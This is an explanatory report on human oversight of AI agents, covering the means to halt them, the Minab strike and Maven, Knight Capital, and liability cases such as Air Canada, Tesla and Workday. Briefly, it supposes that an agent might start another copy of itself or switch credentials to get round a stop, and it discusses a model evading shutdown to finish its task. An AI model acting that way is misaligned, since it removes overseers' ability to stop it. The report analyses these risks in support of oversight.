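People can get worse at monitoring a reliable system the longer they use it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people out of practice at the tasks they must take over when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.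 The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. People also pay less attention over time. Wang and colleagues cite a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months and posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to interrupt the user at a few well-chosen points and to design displays that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate the people who monitor agents and keep them in practice. These remedies come mostly from research on older kinds of automation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring case-by-case approval only for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. That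 would reduce approval fatigue, but a deployer would have to judge the stakes correctly in advance, and the travel company might not have considered an itinerary a high-stakes attachment.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or interrupt the system. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control.

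Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system according to its instructions and, if they have reason to think it poses a risk, tell the developer and suspend its use.

Neither article applies yet. Both were postponed along with the Act's logging rules and take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

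The travel company's Friday review would probably fail this standard, if the bookings agent counted as high-risk at all. The manager had no authority to pause the agent without calling the IT department and no way to spot a bad email before it went out. But the Act mostly requires conditions that make oversight possible. It does not set a share of errors that an overseer must catch, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind contain little about whether people can realistically follow them.

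### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that requiring human oversight of them can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies with this requirement. They depend on people recognising and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the evidence suggests that people do this badly. The promise of a human check still reassures the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or contested algorithm. It also lets the agency and the software's vendor shift responsibility to the employee who makes the final decision.

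In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, partly because they kept full discretion over the sentence. But the company that developed the score treated its formula as a trade secret, so the judges who were supposed to correct for the score's flaws could not examine how it was calculated.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency rather than removing the human. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would review that case before the agency could go ahead.

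People sometimes do catch the machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline where staff saw a computer-generated risk score for each call. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Because the staff were doing their real jobs, the study is in one respect stronger evidence than a laboratory test. Unlike many monitors of AI, however, they could compare the score with evidence that did not come from the algorithm, since they knew what the caller had said and could consult the family's records.

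Mitchell and colleagues' proposals imply another reply, that poor oversight is a design fault developers and employers can fix. Green could accept this and still ask for proof of the fix before anyone relies on the system. That seems reasonable and is often practical. Airports already test security staff by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A company could likewise plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the monitor catches. If the travel company had planted ten misdirected emails and the manager had caught none before they went out, nobody could have called the Friday review a safeguard against leaks.

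### Who gets the blame

Green's worry about the employee with the last word overlaps with the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who rarely flew by hand at that altitude, put the aircraft into a stall. The pilots made serious mistakes, but blaming only them leaves out the automation, which had left them out of practice and then disconnected in an emergency.

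Elish's argument rests on case studies. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, tested how people assign blame. They described fatal accidents in which two drivers shared control of a car, one driving and the other able to intervene, and varied whether each was a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Elish is concerned with this second situation, because a monitor who misses a machine's error has also made a mistake. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries could be unwise.

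Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), however, found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers in difficult situations. People therefore do not go easy on machines in general, and the leniency seems to depend on whether a person was supposed to step in. Beckers and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing Elish's idea. Their participants mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car for a crash, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid it.

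All three studies used invented stories about cars, and a judge or an investigator will hear far more evidence than a participant reads in a few paragraphs. People may also judge the supervisor of an office agent differently. Still, the experiments give an investigator a reason to first work out how much time and information the monitor had, and only then ask witnesses whose fault it was.

### The strike on Minab

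On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The US military was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help find and select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

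That is one target every 86 seconds on average, but the review of the school could have taken longer because teams worked in parallel. If 20 teams had worked around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners may also have approved some of the targets before the war began. To establish whether anyone could have noticed the error, an investigator would need the school's targeting record, including who approved the target, how long they took and what they saw.

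The official account so far comes from leaks. According to the French technology site Developpez, Bloomberg reported that investigators in an internal Pentagon review had concluded that faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on Maven contributed to the strike. Developpez's headline, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* ("Pentagon investigators say Palantir's AI was behind it"), presents one of several contributing factors as the cause. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Newsweek also reported that people ignored warnings.

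Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). In October David Petraeus, a retired US general, gave his opinion that a human had made the final decision at Minab.

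These statements could all be true. The software may have worked as designed on old data, and a person may have approved the target because the system recommended it. That person would have been strictly in the loop, because nothing happened until they agreed. But if they saw only the same outdated images that Maven used, they could not have discovered the mistake, even with more time, unless they also had a recent image or another independent source, as the hotline staff did. Saying that "a human made the final decision" therefore identifies a monitor without showing that the monitor could have noticed the mistake, and it risks making the approver a moral crumple zone.

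Supporters of Maven argue that it makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm to civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for either claim. The rise in deaths does not by itself prove that AI caused it, because wars differ in many other ways. But Green's proposal would put the burden on the military to show that its human checks work at the speed it now operates, and no published evidence shows this. European law would not require such proof, because the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

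## Who could have stopped it?

Even if the support manager had watched the travel company's agent attach one wrong itinerary after another on the Tuesday, the manager would have had to phone the IT department, explain the problem and wait while more emails went out.

Jarmak distinguishes four things a person needs to stop a system: authority, access, tooling and time. Authority is the right to stop it. Access means being able to see what the system is doing and enough of its records and settings to judge whether to step in. Tooling is a working means of stopping it, such as a command that cancels the agent's credentials. Time is the interval before the action becomes irreversible. Crane had the authority to stop the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, but the deletion took nine seconds, which was too little time to step in.

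### Responsibility should not exceed control

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, apply a rule from earlier research on people and machines to AI. It can be written as

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. Ability includes perceiving the situation, deciding, acting, and having the necessary tools and time, which covers three of Jarmak's four conditions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that final authority alone is not enough. A manager with the last word on hiring may merely approve an AI system's recommendations without assessing the candidates.

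Jarmak applies the rule to software teams. After an incident, organisations often hold the engineer who approved the action responsible, or whoever happened to be on call. If that engineer could not have stopped the action, she sees two coherent remedies. The organisation can give the engineer what was missing, or it can move the responsibility to someone who already has all four. The right person to question therefore depends on what was missing:

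| Missing | Example | Who should answer for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The manager sees bad emails going out but needs the IT department's agreement to pause the agent | Whoever assigned the monitoring without the right to pause |
| Access | An engineer may cancel an update but cannot see the records that would show a need to | Whoever decided what the engineer could see |
| Tooling | A "stop" button closes the chat window while the agent keeps working in the background | Whoever built the button, and the deployer if it never tested it |
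| Time | A deletion takes effect in seconds, with no way to undo it | Whoever let it take effect at once when a delay was practical |

Someone who could not have stopped the system may still be accountable for something else. A manager who knows that nobody can pause the agent at weekends, and never mentions it, has failed in a duty they could easily have met.

Under this rule, a company can't escape responsibility by giving nobody the power to stop its agent. Responsibility moves to whoever chose to run the agent that way, because they could have chosen otherwise. People at the bottom of an organisation can also be responsible. Uber's operator in Tempe would have had all four things if she had been watching the road. But Uber controlled much more than she did, so under the rule it was more responsible.

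The rule is a principle for assigning responsibility, and Jarmak found no strong evidence on how often software teams assign it wrongly. She suggests a test in which someone tries to stop a real action using the responsible person's own account. A demonstration by an administrator is a poor substitute, because administrators can usually do more than that person can. The tester also records the point after which stopping the action no longer helps.

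### Knight Capital

The best-documented case of automated action that nobody stopped in time involved ordinary trading software, not AI. On 1 August 2012, a fault occurred at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers, brought a case over it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

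In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to be checked. The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that marker activated the old function on the eighth server.

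Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. But in 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed shares and didn't test Power Peg again. So when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders after Knight had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

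From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

Even after trading began, senior staff had poor access to information. They saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where the trades came from, because the account held trades from several sources. The program they used to monitor risk sent no automatic alerts and did not display account limits. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and showed inaccurate figures.

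Knight also lacked good tools for stopping the router. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. Knight knew how to build such a control, because some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned.

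Knight had also given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, which left their authority uncertain. They looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, but here it did not stop the trading, and it caused those seven servers to run Power Peg too.

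The SEC brought its case against the firm, not the technician who had missed a server. This fits the principle, since the firm controlled the procedures, the limits and the monitoring. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and pay $12 million (SEC, 2013). The payment was less than 3% of the trading loss the fault had caused, so the loss was by far the larger deterrent.

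### The market access rule

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 and had never enforced before this case. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. A broker must have controls that block orders above preset financial limits and orders that are clearly mistaken or duplicated. It must keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year.

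With narrow exceptions, the controls must also be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a broker cannot let customers trade through its connection and leave them to decide when to stop. Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. If something goes wrong, the SEC already knows which firm had to be able to block the orders and who certified its controls.

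In March 2012, less than five months before the loss, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The wording was an accident, and the chief executive had not noticed it, but the SEC still treated it as a violation.

Better wording in the certificate would not have stopped the router. Knight's reviews had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices and the firm lost almost $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. A certificate makes it clear who must answer for a control, but it is reliable only if the control has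 been properly tested.

### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's failures could all occur with an AI agent. A company may send warnings to people who don't read them, set limits that block nothing, or leave an agent running while engineers look for the cause of a problem. The SEC's main technical criticism was that Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check at the last point before they reached the market. An agent's deployer can make the same mistake by checking what users ask for but not what the agent is about to do.

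Other parts of the Knight case are harder to apply to agents. Knight ran the router on its own servers and could disconnect it without anyone's help, whereas an agent may depend on four or five companies. Knight could also have caught the fault by counting orders, since far more left the router than entered it. Counting would catch few of an agent's mistakes. The email to the wrong Martin Hale, for example, was a single message of ordinary length to a real customer.

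The router also had no way to get around a stop. An AI agent with the right tools might start another copy of itself or use a different credential, so cancelling one process may not be enough. Knight's loss was enormous, but it could sell the shares it had bought by mistake. An agent's mistake may be impossible to reverse, for example if it sends someone's passport number to a stranger.

### Who can halt an AI system today

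At least five kinds of party may be able to stop an AI system, but each can reach only part of it:

| Party | What it can stop | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own task, and any access they granted to the agent | Other people's agents, and work already handed to another service |
| Deployer | Every copy of the agent it runs, along with their accounts and permissions | The same model in other companies' products |
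| Developer | Access to a model on its own servers, for one customer or for everyone | Copies on other people's machines |
| Hosting company | The computers, network connections and accounts it provides | Copies hosted elsewhere |
| Regulator | Conduct by any party it can identify and lawfully order to stop | Anyone it cannot identify or who is outside its jurisdiction |

The parties further down the table can usually stop more, but they tend to know less about any single task. A hosting company sees that a computer is busy but may not know that an agent on it is emailing strangers. Shutting down the computer may also stop harmless work.

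Regulators are usually the slowest to stop a system, because they act by ordering others to do it. Arizona suspended Uber's testing only after Elaine Herzberg's death. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the developer still has to carry out the order.

In the Rathbun case, GitHub could have suspended the agent's account. Any of the model companies could have closed the operator's account if it had known which account was the operator's. Because the operator switched between models, closing one account might only have interrupted the agent. The operator could have shut the agent down completely at any time.

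Models with released weights are even harder to stop. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, it can't delete the copies that people already have or cut off their access. If a regulator orders a recall, the developer can only stop distributing the model and ask people to delete it.

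Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the people who run copies of it can halt them, and so can whoever hosts their computers. On Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' principle, the developer should not answer for failing to switch off a copy it can't reach. It should still answer for the decision to publish, which was its last chance to control who could run the model. Publishing also benefits companies that use the weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model from them without warning.

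### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's emergency brake

All of this assumes that the system stops when someone tells it to. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which sets out principles for training the company's own models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must regard any violation of the code as a failure. A model that evaded a shutdown to finish its task would therefore have failed, even if the result was good.

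Microsoft invited public comments on the draft for six weeks. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) explains that the company had not yet used the principles in training. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide models from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of what Microsoft intends, not of how any current model behaves. Training a model on the principles would not guarantee that it follows them in every situation.

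In an article on X on 10 October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat every advanced model as an insider risk, like an employee with access to important systems who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's influence. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that he wanted an authorised person to be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task" at any time. Nadella saw a need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so the controls on what a model can reach and do would sit outside the model and not depend on its cooperation.

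He included both closed models and those with released weights, and added that a model provider's assurances do not relieve the deployer of responsibility. This position suits Microsoft, which supplies models to other companies and sells software for managing them. The advice is still sound, because the deployer decides which accounts and data an agent can use and can usually cut off that access fastest. A deployer that runs released weights has even more need of its own way to stop the agent, because it has no provider to call in an emergency.

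Nadella's proposal covers authority and tooling, and his principle that every meaningful action should leave a readable, tamper-proof record would help with access. Giving people enough time to intervene is harder. An emergency brake would probably not have saved PocketOS's database, because the deletion was over too quickly. The AI Act's requirement that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems has the same weakness. For actions that fast, a deployer needs a delay, an approval step, or a limit that blocks the action automatically.

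### Why people hesitate

Stopping a system can cause harm. Suppose the travel company's other agent, which handles refunds, sends a customer $300 through a payment service and then records the payment. If someone stops the agent after it sends the money but before it records the payment, its records will show the refund as unpaid. When the agent restarts, it may pay the customer again.

Jarmak describes a way to prevent this. The agent records what it intends to do, with a unique identifier, before it contacts the payment service. After a restart, it repeats the request with the same identifier, so the service can recognise the repeat and return the first result without sending more money. If the service can't do that, a person has to compare the two companies' records before the agent continues. No such method helps with an action that is harmful when half complete, such as moving a database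 by deleting the old copy before the new one is ready.

Halting a system also interrupts its useful work. If Knight had disconnected its router immediately, Knight could not have used it to fill customers' orders. The staff kept the router connected while they looked for the fault, but the SEC's order does not establish whether the prospect of interrupting those orders made anyone hesitate.

A simple calculation shows why hesitation is likely even when stopping is the right choice. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is real, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

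*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose pausing the bookings agent for an afternoon costs the travel company $2,000, and a continuing leak would cost $100,000. The company should pause the agent whenever the chance of a real leak is above 2,000 / 100,000 = 2%. But when the chance is only just above 2%, about 49 of every 50 pauses will be unnecessary. Each pause has a visible cost, and when one does prevent a leak, the manager may be unable to prove it. A manager who has to justify every pause will soon start waiting for stronger evidence.

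The company can make pausing the agent easier by deciding in advance what should trigger a pause, so that the manager is following a rule and not taking a personal risk. It can also let the manager pause only part of the agent's work. If the agent is attaching the wrong files, the manager could block attachments and let it keep answering simple questions. Automatic limits remove the manager's hesitation, but they also produce false alarms. Uber suppressed emergency braking in its test cars because it feared false alarms.

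Jarmak also recommends testing agents by stopping them at several points during a task, including just after an outside service has acted but before the agent has recorded the result. The tester then checks whether the agent recovers without repeating anything. If the travel company had tested its refunds agent this way, it would have found the double payment before a customer did, and the manager would have known whether it was safe to press stop.

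## Who is liable, and what happens when the chain cannot be reconstructed?

When nobody stops an AI system in time, the people it harms can usually only ask for compensation. To get it, they need someone the law will hold liable and enough evidence to convince a court. Claimants have four main routes to a liable party and can try more than one.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
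| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused harm of the kind the duty covers | A chatbot's wrong advice about air fares |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the damage | A fatal crash in a Tesla |
| Agency and employment | Someone committed a wrong while doing work on another's behalf | Software that rejects job applicants |
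| Contract | The defendant made a binding promise and broke it, usually causing a loss | A driving feature that never arrived |

In most common-law courts, a civil claimant has to show that each point is more likely true than not. If missing records leave the court unable to tell what happened, it will usually reject the claim.

### Negligence and the Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but staff later told Moffatt that they could not. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, Moffatt claimed the C$880 fare difference. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024.

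The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a branch of negligence that covers careless statements. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on it. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the damages came to C$650.88.

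Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the claim "a remarkable submission", and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

Moffatt's evidence was unusually simple. A screenshot preserved the chatbot's words, so nobody needed the airline's logs, and the tribunal inferred carelessness without examining how the chatbot was built or tested. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. In a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described the ruling as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

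A claimant who has to prove carelessness in detail faces a harder task. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, describes a test named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under this test, a defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose the travel company could have checked every recipient's address for $1,000 a year, and that without the check there was a 5% chance each year of a leak costing $50,000. The expected loss was $2,500 a year, so omitting the check was negligent. But the other Martin Hale would have to get these figures from the company, and the company may never have estimated *P*.

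### Product liability and Tesla's Autopilot

Product liability concerns the state of the product more than the manufacturer's conduct. In American law, a manufacturer is strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, for a flaw that occurred when it made a particular item. Design claims are often harder to win, because many courts ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer. Herbosch points out that most AI errors come from training, which courts usually treat as part of the design. Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to warn users of a danger.

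*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a court can divide fault between a manufacturer and a driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

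McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family separately, and their case against Tesla went to trial. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, it set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share of that was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total to $243 million. In the Tempe case, Uber settled, so no jury compared the company's fault with the operator's.

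Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber asked the court to vacate the verdict, partly because it thinks the ruling would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

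Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues in a brief that Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The plaintiffs tried the case on strict liability alone, which requires no fault. The foundation adds that Autopilot met industry standards, that Tesla worked to reduce driver misuse, and that McGee was mainly to blame. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on similar facts.

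The argument about strict liability is serious, because a jury that only had to find a defect might punish a company for an honest mistake. The argument about McGee is weaker, because his 67% reflects how his fault compared with Tesla's, whereas punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was.

The amount at stake also depends on how the court limits punitive damages. If the verdict survives, Florida's attorney general wants them capped at three times the net compensatory damages, and the Washington Legal Foundation wants them capped at an equal amount. If the court applies these ratios to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, the total would fall to about $170 million or $85 million, respectively. The $200 million punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share but only about 1.6 times the full $129 million in compensatory damages.

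### The missing crash data

The Benavides case nearly went to trial without the most useful record in it. After a crash, a Tesla packages its camera, sensor and Autopilot data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked for this data and for a video based on it. Tesla maintained that it had never received a complete snapshot from McGee's car.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. A hacker known online as greentheonly examined a copy of the data and within minutes found the crash data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui describe the recovery in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* and cite a Tesla software engineer's testimony that someone at the company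 had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" its central copy. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

The recovered data supported both sides to some extent. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, that was roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs also said other data would show the radar detecting the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet, almost four seconds away.

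The plaintiffs asked the judge to enter judgment against Tesla as a penalty, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective without further proof. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains that courts usually reserve such severe penalties for parties that acted wilfully or in bad faith. Courts also require that the conduct prejudiced the other side and that a lesser penalty would not be enough. Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose. She made Tesla repay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data, but they still had to prove the defect at trial.

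Tesla has since called the dispute over the data "irrelevant", but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict. If so, the jury may have punished a failure that the judge thought was not proved well enough to justify a severe penalty. The plaintiffs were also lucky that the police had kept the computers. Greentheonly says that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could no longer extract the data from a newly crashed car.

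### Workday as the employers' agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the principal. The principal is often liable for what the agent does in that role, as an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongdoing. An AI agent cannot be an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person. The tribunal in the Air Canada case avoided the problem by treating the chatbot's statement as the airline's own.

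In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff argues that a software vendor can be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening software discriminated against him, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) explains. Workday was not his prospective employer, because the jobs were at other companies, but federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, because its software allegedly rejected some applicants and recommended others. Under this reasoning, a company that only sold employers a spreadsheet for sorting applications would not be their agent.

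On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed most of the later additions to the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she applied California's discrimination law to applicants and jobs outside the state because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software used signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to reject people. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure.

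These rulings decide only what the plaintiffs may try to prove. Workday denies discriminating and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. But the theory that Workday is an agent could make accountability much easier to trace, because it would let applicants sue the company that has most of the evidence. An applicant rejected by dozens of employers may not know which of them used AI, while Workday can compare how its software treated applicants across many employers.

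### What a contract can and can't do

A contract claim can be the easiest to prove because the claimant does not need to show why the system failed. Marc Dobin, an attorney in Washington state, paid $10,600 for Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in 2021 and traded in the car the next year without getting access to the feature. In June 2025, according to Thadani and Siddiqui, an arbitrator awarded him a full refund because Tesla had not delivered what it promised. He needed the terms of the purchase and proof that he never received the feature, but he did not need sensor data.

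But a contract mainly benefits the people who signed it, and Naibel Benavides Leon had bought nothing from Tesla. Customers may also have agreed to terms that limit what they can recover, although a company that relies on such terms must produce them. Air Canada referred to its contract with Moffatt in its defence, but never gave the tribunal the relevant part.

### Making the defendant explain

Courts had ways to handle missing evidence long before AI. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had been in charge of him while he was unconscious could be called on to explain what they had done.

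Four years later, in *Summers v. Tice*, the same court considered two hunters who had both carelessly fired towards a third man. He was hit in the eye and couldn't prove which hunter had shot him. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury, and held both liable when neither could.

These cases offer some help to someone harmed by an AI agent. Ybarra's reasoning suits an injured outsider who has no access to the companies' records. The hunters' case is harder to apply because both hunters had been careless, whereas when several companies contribute to one AI agent, only one may have made a mistake.

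Herbosch also suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice law. If a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only some of the time, nobody can know whether it would have saved a particular patient. Some courts therefore award damages for the lost chance, equal to the total harm multiplied by the probability that the doctor caused it.

Suppose a failure causes a $30,000 loss, and three companies are equally likely to have caused it. Under the ordinary rule, the claimant loses against each of them, because a probability of one third falls short of "more likely than not". Under Herbosch's suggestion, each company would pay

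⅓ × $30,000 = $10,000

and the claimant would recover everything. But two companies that did nothing wrong would each pay $10,000 as well, and a court would still need evidence for the probabilities.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has written more generous rules into legislation. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers disagreed over whether it covered software on its own. A substantial update can bring an older AI system under the new rules. A claim proceeds roughly as follows:

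1. The claimant identifies a product and its manufacturer. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The maker of a defective component, such as a language model, can be liable along with the maker of the finished product.
2. The claimant shows damage of a kind the directive covers. This includes death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Property does not count if it was only for professional use, and data does not count if it had any professional use at all. Only individuals can claim.
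3. If the claimant has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
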